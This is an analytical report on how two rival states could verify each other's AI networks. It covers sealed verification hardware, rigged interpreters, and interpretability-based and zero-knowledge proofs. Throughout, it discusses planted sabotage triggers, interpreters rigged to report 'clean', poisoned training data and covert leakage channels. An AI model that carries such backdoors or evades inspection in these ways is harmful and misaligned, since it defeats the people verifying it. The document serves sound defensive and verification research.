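Enclaves, neutral sites and repeat runs all depend on chips, and decades of work on warhead inspection produced no electronic device that both sides trusted. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes instead that each state trust only a small device of its own, and that the two devices check each other's work.

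Cankaya designed the system to confirm that a data centre has run only the work it declared. Monitors on the network cables send the inspector fingerprints of the traffic, and the inspector can later demand the full records behind a random sample of those fingerprints. The records go into a sealed environment inside the host's facility, where machines repeat the computation to check whether it gives the declared result.

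Repeating AI computations takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya therefore divides the work between a small trusted core and a powerful commercial machine. The core might be a simple circuit that compares bits and checks signatures. It sends the machine instructions and inputs but withholds the answer that the host has claimed, so that a rigged machine can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation to match it.

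For A and B, an inspection could follow these steps:

1. A submits its network, the agreed coding tasks and the activations that it says the network produced on them.
2. Each state's trusted core sends the network and the tasks to its own powerful machine, but not the claimed activations.
3. Each machine runs the network and returns the activations it gets, which the core compares with A's claim.
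4. Each machine runs the agreed interpreter on those activations, and the two cores compare the verdicts.
5. If the verdicts match, the answer leaves the sealed environment over a cable that both states watch.

If A rigs its machine to answer "clean" and B's machine answers "sabotage", B sees the mismatch. If B rigs its machine to send out part of the weights, A can see it, because a glass splitter gives A a copy of everything B's machine sends. A can also pass the answer through its own device, which resends the signal at a different time and so removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets B confirm that A's device didn't change the answer.

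Both states have to trust only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosure. These contain no computing logic, so either state can take a sample to its laboratory and examine it completely. Kowitt and colleagues had to build their warhead detector's whole calculation out of similarly simple parts. Cankaya uses simple parts only to control where information goes, so the calculation can be as complicated as a language model.

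The design also requires the two states to use different equipment, because a shared flaw could make both machines give the same wrong answer. But the machines must produce identical results when they work properly, so rounding is again a problem. A yes-or-no verdict makes agreement easier, because tiny differences can change the verdict only when a score is almost exactly at the threshold.

Some mismatches will be accidents, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The two states would need a procedure for telling these from cheating, and a limit on how many mismatches they accept, because B could cause faults on purpose to send itself information one bit at a time. This is still a working draft, which Cankaya published mainly so that other researchers could find its mistakes.

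### Two honest machines can agree on a wrong verdict

Cankaya's system can confirm that the agreed interpreter ran on real activations from A's network, but not that the interpreter's verdict is true. If the interpreter is rigged, A's and B's machines will both run it correctly and produce the same false "clean" verdict.

Cankaya recognises this gap. A machine can easily check whether a network is on an approved list by comparing fingerprints, but deciding whether a new network belongs on the list takes judgement. Fixed rules such as keyword matching tend to fail against somebody who is trying to evade them. The design allows AI inspectors to decide which networks to approve, but doesn't specify which inspectors to use or what standard they should apply.

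The host keeps its records and can't alter them without changing their fingerprints, so the inspector can examine them again years later with better software. If A hides sabotage from this year's interpreter, it still has to worry that a later one will find it. This deters A less if B finds the sabotage only after A has used the security holes.

Instead of agreeing on one interpreter, A and B could each bring their own. B would have less reason to fear a rigged verdict, but A would be letting a rival's secret tool read its network. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that shows whether a military AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would tell the inspector how to hide from the model. A would want to check B's interpreter for such tests, and B would then want to check the tool A used to do so. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?"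 problem and don't claim to have solved it.

One suggestion is to compare tools from many developers and investigate whenever their results differ. If B's interpreter reported sabotage and interpreters from three neutral countries didn't, A would have a reasonable defence. B might reply that all three were built from the same open model and had the same blind spot.

### Why the making of a tool matters more than its test results

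B can test the interpreter on practice networks however it was made, but a perfect score wouldn't rule out a planted trick. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in a 2022 theoretical result, cited by Srivastava and colleagues, that a model's maker can hide behaviour that testing will not find. So if A alone made the interpreter, B can't make up for that with more tests.

Checking how the interpreter was made gives better evidence against deliberate rigging. If B has seen the training data, helped draw the random numbers and reproduced the weights, A could not have secretly added anything outside that data. But a million training examples are too many for people to read carefully, and A could have included a few thousand that teach the interpreter to overlook a certain kind of security hole. B could reduce this risk by generating the data with a published program, or by replacing a random half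 of A's examples with its own.

Testing is still useful for finding unintended faults. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, oracles learned not to report a secret word although nobody had rigged them, and reproducing their training would only have reproduced the fault. Tests can reveal such faults because nobody designed the faults to escape detection. B therefore needs both test results and the tool's history, but should put the history first, because it can't tell from a good score alone whether the tool works or its maker prepared it for the test.

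### Which limits an outsider can confirm

The table ranks the limits from easiest to hardest to confirm. Lack of memory has its own row because it is the part of myopia that an outsider can check most directly.

| Limit | What both states can confirm | What they can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Only a listed answer left the sealed environment | The answer is true |
| No memory between runs | Each run began with the agreed file and nothing else | The weights have no aims of their own |
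| Non-agentic | The interpreter had no choice of tests or tools | It does no planning while it works out its answer |
| Single-task | The program asked one question, and training covered only that question | A large model answers that question and not an easier one |
| Myopic | Training scored each answer separately | The model's reasoning ignores the future |

Restricted output comes first because A and B can enforce it with a short filter and a monitored cable, without knowing anything about the interpreter. The leakage bound then applies if the enclosure blocks every other way for information to get out.

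Memory is nearly as easy to check, because A and B can compare the file's fingerprint before every run and cut the power afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Nvidia's enclaves had no built-in way to guarantee that no data stayed behind, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on. Cankaya describes a stronger check, in which the inspector fills the whole memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. The machine can answer correctly and quickly only if it has kept all the random data, which leaves no room for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for a group of AI chips and several hours for their storage drives.

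Both states can also confirm that an interpreter is non-agentic in the practical sense by reading the surrounding program to see whether it lets the interpreter choose prompts or tools. An agent limited to a few functions would be almost as easy to confine, but its choices would be harder to explain.

Whether A and B can check the single-task limit depends on the type of tool. Everyone can see that a probe only computes one weighted sum. With a language model, A and B can confirm which question the program gives the model and which examples the model trained on, but they can't confirm that the model reads the network's aim instead of taking a shortcut such as reviewing the code.

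Myopic reasoning comes last because it is purely a property of how the model reaches its answers. A and B can repeat the training and confirm that no answer was rewarded for later events. But if the training gave the model long-term aims, a successful repeat would reproduce those aims too. No experiment has yet shown that a capable model reasons myopically, so the case for relying on this limit is still theoretical.

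This ranking suits A better than B. A's greatest fear is leaks, which restricted output and wiped memory mainly prevent, so A can get strong assurance without trusting the interpreter. B most fears a false "clean" result, and to guard against that it has to rely mostly on how the interpreter was made. Shumailov and colleagues' proposal has the same imbalance, since it uses filters and resets to enforce the limits on output and memory but assumes that the model is trustworthy.

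## When is a weaker tool that both sides trust better than a stronger one?

The interpreters that outsiders can check most thoroughly, such as probes, tend to be the weakest. An agent built on a large model may find more, but B can't rule out that somebody has rigged it. Whether B should prefer the probe depends on how much more the agent would find and how strongly B suspects that the agent is rigged.

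### Misses and rigging

A simple model shows how these two considerations trade off. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that A's network really does contain sabotage. Let *m* be the miss rate of an honest tool, and *s* the probability that somebody has rigged the tool to answer "clean" every time. The sabotage then gets through with probability

(1 − *s*) × *m* + *s*

Suppose a broad tool misses 10% of violations and a narrow one misses 40%, and either would miss every violation if it were rigged. B has checked the narrow tool carefully and puts the chance that it is rigged at only 2%, so B can expect it to miss 41.2% of violations (0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02). The broad tool misses 10% if B trusts it completely, and each percentage point of suspicion that it is rigged adds 0.9 points. The narrow tool becomes the better choice once B's suspicion of the broad one exceeds about 35%.

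B also wants to know how far a "clean" verdict should reassure it. Suppose B puts the chance of sabotage at 10% before the inspection, and honest tools of both kinds wrongly accuse 5% of innocent networks. Bayes' rule gives B's estimate after a "clean" verdict as

0.1 × *g* / (0.1 × *g* + 0.9 × *i*)

Here *g* is the chance that a guilty network gets a "clean" verdict, given by the first formula, and *i* is the chance that an innocent network gets one, which is (1 − *s*) × 0.95 + *s*.

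| Tool | B's suspicion of rigging | Sabotage that gets through | B's estimate after "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Broad | 20% | 28% | 3.1% |
| Broad | 50% | 55% | 5.9% |
| Narrow | 2% | 41.2% | 4.6% |

If B were certain that somebody had rigged the tool, its estimate would stay at 10%.

A tool rigged to answer "clean" never produces an accusation, so the risk of such rigging doesn't make an accusation less believable. But because most networks in the model are clean, an accusation from the broad tool is right only 67% of the time, and one from the narrow tool 57%. A would have good reason to demand confirmation.

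Judging by tests of deception detectors and by AuditBench's hardest models, real tools probably miss more than these hypothetical ones. When the stronger tool has only a small advantage, it takes less suspicion to rule it out. If the broad tool missed 50% of violations and the narrow one 60%, the narrow tool would be the better choice once suspicion of the broad one passed about 22%.

The model also leaves out deterrence. If A has rigged a tool, it knows its sabotage will pass inspection, so the inspection doesn't deter it. A tool that A hasn't rigged might deter it, even if the tool catches only 60% of violations. This favours the narrow tool, unless A can practise against it beforehand, which is easier with a fixed probe than with most other tools.

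### A tool that the host refuses

A tool detects nothing if A won't let it in. If A accepts a tool with probability *a*, the tool catches sabotage with probability *a* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*). The narrow tool catches 58.8% of violations if A is certain to accept it. At 20% suspicion, the broad tool catches 72% if A accepts it, so it outperforms the narrow tool only if the chance of acceptance is above 82%. B could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, but an innocent state with valuable secrets might refuse too.

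*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar case in the negotiations for a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection.

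Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. An analyst with better software learns more about violations from the same data, but also more about everything else. The monitored state therefore restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain and likely to ask for more access. Daley writes about monitoring computing power, but a stronger interpreter would worry A for the same reason. Restricting the interpreter's output should help, because the leakage bound holds however capable the interpreter is.

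According to Daley, the three and the seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. B can use the model to calculate that a "clean" verdict leaves a 3.1% or a 4.6% chance of sabotage, but not to decide whether either figure is low enough to sign a treaty.

If A accepts both tools, B can use both. Sabotage would then go undetected only if both tools missed it. At 20% suspicion of the broad tool, that would happen 11.5% of the time if the tools' failures were independent (0.28 × 0.412). They probably wouldn't be, since well-hidden sabotage is hard for every tool to find. In the worst case, the narrow tool catches nothing that the broad tool misses, and the figure stays at 28%. Using both tools would also produce more false alarms, because an innocent network would have to pass both inspections.

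### A strong tool to search and a simple one to check

False alarms matter less if the two states can easily check each accusation. They can then search with a powerful interpreter without having to trust it, because a simple program can test whether each finding is real.

Mathematicians already work this way with AI. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI agents wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning.

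To make its finding checkable, the interpreter has to predict something that a program can test. "The network is hostile to B" is too vague. A useful report would contain:

- a coding task, including the customer's name and country;
- the security hole that the network will leave, such as a password that opens the finished program;
- a change to the task that should make the hole disappear, such as a different country.

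The checker gives the network the task, tries the password on the resulting program, and repeats this with the country changed. One hole might be an accident, so the checker would run many pairs of tasks, like the thousand pairs suggested earlier for testing an agent's findings. Suppose that in 60 of those pairs only one of the two programs has a hole, and that 50 of those 60 programs are for B's customer. If the country made no difference, 50 or more would be for B's customer only about once in 12 million tries. This calculation doesn't require anyone to interpret the activations. The trusted core is a machine that runs the network correctly, a short script and some counting.

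The checker also helps A keep its secrets. A prompt that the interpreter writes can carry hidden secrets, just as a written report can. If the checker sits inside the sealed environment, it can release the prompt only if the test succeeds. A rigged interpreter could then smuggle secrets out in the prompt only if it had also found real sabotage.

B could bring several interpreters, including one it built alone, because the check works the same way wherever a finding comes from. If three interpreters each missed 40% of violations and their failures were independent, only 6.4% would get past all three. A would still object to letting a rival's tools read its network.

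### Explanations that predict behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same division of labour to study unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out an odd behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

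Anyone who can run the model can check this result by repeating the experiment, so they don't have to trust the investigator's judgement. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2 with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues then used these experiments to grade interpretability tools. They gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs the system could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in free text, or a tool that lists labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions for either main target model, and this held for predictors from three AI companies. Running Claude Fable 5 overnight to optimise the use of each tool did not help either.

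The tools usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but rarely connected the two. The free-text tool stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This result casts doubt on the assumption that a broad tool misses far fewer violations. Similar tools had helped in AuditBench and other tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour by narrow training often leaves traces, such as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. A's sabotage might leave similar traces, but A would have a strong reason to remove them.

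A and B need the interpreter mainly to suggest which edit to try, and the study didn't measure that directly. The researchers didn't let the predictor edit the prompt, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting the result. In an inspection, the checker could run the experiment. There is a little discouraging evidence from Karvonen and colleagues, who looked at four published cases in which the free-text tool had led researchers to a cause and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

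In another experiment, they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. In the hint test by Li and colleagues, by contrast, a model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. So for some questions at least, B might lose nothing by using an interpreter that isn't a copy of A's network.

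### Why "clean" is harder to check than "sabotage"

A separate check protects A from false accusations, as it does with an agent's findings, but B still has nothing to test when the interpreter reports nothing. In the model, a perfect checker would raise the reliability of confirmed accusations from 67% to 100%, but the same share of sabotage would still get through.

The difficulty comes from the form of the two claims. Write *V*(*x*) = 1 if the network commits sabotage on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't:

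- "Sabotage" means that *V*(*x*) = 1 for at least one *x*.
- "Clean" means that *V*(*x*) = 0 for every *x*.

A single example can prove sabotage, but a "clean" verdict is a claim about every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 fragments long, far more than anyone could test.

Random tests can still put an upper bound on how common violations are. If the network sabotages a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* random tasks all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 10,000 clean tasks, B can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.03%. That would be reassuring if sabotage affected ordinary tasks at random, but if it depends on an exact phrase that only A knows, *p* is practically zero and the network will almost certainly pass.

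Daley concludes about AI monitoring in general that "We will not prove the negative." That is probably right about any agreement in the near future, but some negatives can be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem is a claim of absence about infinitely many cases: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A computer can check its proof. Mathematicians managed this because they had an exact statement and somebody found a proof. A and B have no exact statement of what it means for a network to be free of sabotage, and no proof that either side's network meets it.

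### Proofs built from explanations

Researchers have begun to build such proofs for very small networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. A computer can test all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers wanted to use an explanation of how the networks operate to prove nearly as much with far less computation.

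They found that the networks give larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number with the most weight. They used this explanation to design calculations on a network's parameters, and proved that the accuracy these calculations guarantee can never exceed the network's true accuracy. If the explanation fits a network badly, the guaranteed accuracy is low, but the guarantee still holds. An untrusted interpreter could therefore supply the explanation, and A and B would need to trust only the mathematics and the calculation.

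| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs on which the network may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 5 million |

The second method gives up less than five percentage points and takes about four million times less work. But its proof of average accuracy would still be a poor guarantee for B against rare sabotage, because a network could hide a trigger among the 790,000 inputs that the proof doesn't cover.

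Larger networks are much harder to prove things about. An explanation always leaves out some of a network's computation, and the proof has to assume that the missing part does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case assumptions compound from one component to the next until the guarantee becomes worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this strictness as useful and recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee.

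By 2026 the method had worked only on single layers of small language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activations at many layers with one shared list of features. On a model with 33 million weights, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for one type of layer but not for the whole model.

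Other researchers try to prove claims that hold for every input close to a given one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified stand-ins that many tools use to label a network's features. Replacing words with synonyms could change the labels drastically. In one example, it made a sentence about growing a pathogen seem to be about workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far a stand-in could differ from the real network across all the synonyms they allowed. Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 lowered the proven limit by about 90%.

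Even after retraining, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay among the most active. They also had to analyse each layer separately, because the proof software couldn't handle the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies how a network's attention behaves only for inputs close to a given one. A and B might one day use such methods to prove that no rewording of a particular coding task sets off the sabotage, but the proof wouldn't cover a trigger that looked nothing like that task.

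### Questioning a machine that nobody trusts

Some claims that something doesn't exist are easier to check by questioning whoever makes them than by searching. For example, a powerful but untrusted machine might claim that two graphs, each made of dots joined by lines, are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. There may be too many rearrangements to try, but a simple checker can secretly pick one of the graphs, shuffle its dots and ask the machine which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, the machine can always work out the answer. If they are the same, it can only guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

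Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It exposes a machine's false claim because the shuffled graph then contains no sign of where it came from. To use this method, A and B would need questions about A's network that an interpreter could answer reliably only if the network were clean. Nobody has found such questions.

Neural networks might learn to ask useful questions without such a mathematical structure. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), one network learns to send evidence with its answers, and another learns to judge that evidence. The paper compares this game to problems in which a "yes" comes with short evidence that is easy to check. An accusation has this form, unlike a "clean" verdict.

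*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the idea to longer exchanges between a weak trusted network and one or more strong untrusted ones. It reports tests on a small graph problem and on checking code with large language models. Code checking is fairly close to what B needs. But a verifier that learned its questions in training doesn't automatically have a one-in-a-million guarantee, and an unfamiliar prover might find a way to fool it. B would also have to trust the verifier's training, the same difficulty it had with the interpreter, though for a smaller network.

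### What zero-knowledge proofs can cover

Zero-knowledge proofs have reached much larger networks because they prove a simpler claim: that a particular network produced a particular output from a particular input. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a procedure that would suit an inspection:

1. The inspector chooses what to measure, such as the network's error on a set of texts.
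2. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint and prevents it from changing them later.
3. Only then does the inspector choose the test inputs.
4. The host runs the network and proves that the result is correct without showing the weights.

A couldn't tailor its network to the test, and B could check the result without a sealed room. The same technique could in principle cover a probe's reading, since a probe adds only one weighted sum to the network's computation. For 512 word fragments, Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds of proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up timings of separate operations on artificial data to get these totals.

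Methods for proving what a model computed have improved quickly. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the proof for one matrix multiplication from a 671-billion-weight model took 204,138 seconds (about 57 hours) on a workstation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the whole computation of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 word fragments in 92.5 seconds with one graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per word fragment. In the two systems that report a comparison, proving makes the computation 10 to 1,000 times slower.

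At Sable's speed, A could prove its network's behaviour on ten thousand coding tasks of that length in about 11 days on one processor, for roughly $640. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, and a single inspection of this size would produce about half that many.

Sable and FlashProve also prove a slightly different computation from the one that normally runs, because both replace the network's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which are easier to prove things about. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version of the model picked the same next word fragment as the original 86.3% of the time. A's network could therefore behave well in the version B checks but differently in the version A sells, unless the agreement also required A to sell the version it had proved.

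*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking random samples of the original computation. The method is meant for customers who want to know whether a company ran the model they paid for. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a few altered word fragments could fall within the limit, which is enough to open a security hole.

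None of these systems proves anything about inputs that nobody ran. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of a model's safety. If somebody found a proof that A's network never commits sabotage, A could use zero-knowledge methods to convince B without revealing the proof, but those methods don't help find the proof.

A could instead try to prove how it trained the network. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose recording the computation during training and proving later that it followed a specification fixed in advance. They estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months and list 13 problems to solve first. Such a proof could cover the whole training run without giving B the data or the weights. If the agreed specification ruled out training examples of sabotage,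 B would have evidence that A hadn't deliberately planted a trigger, without having to guess what the trigger was. B would still have to decide which examples count as sabotage, and the network might have learned something that neither state intended.
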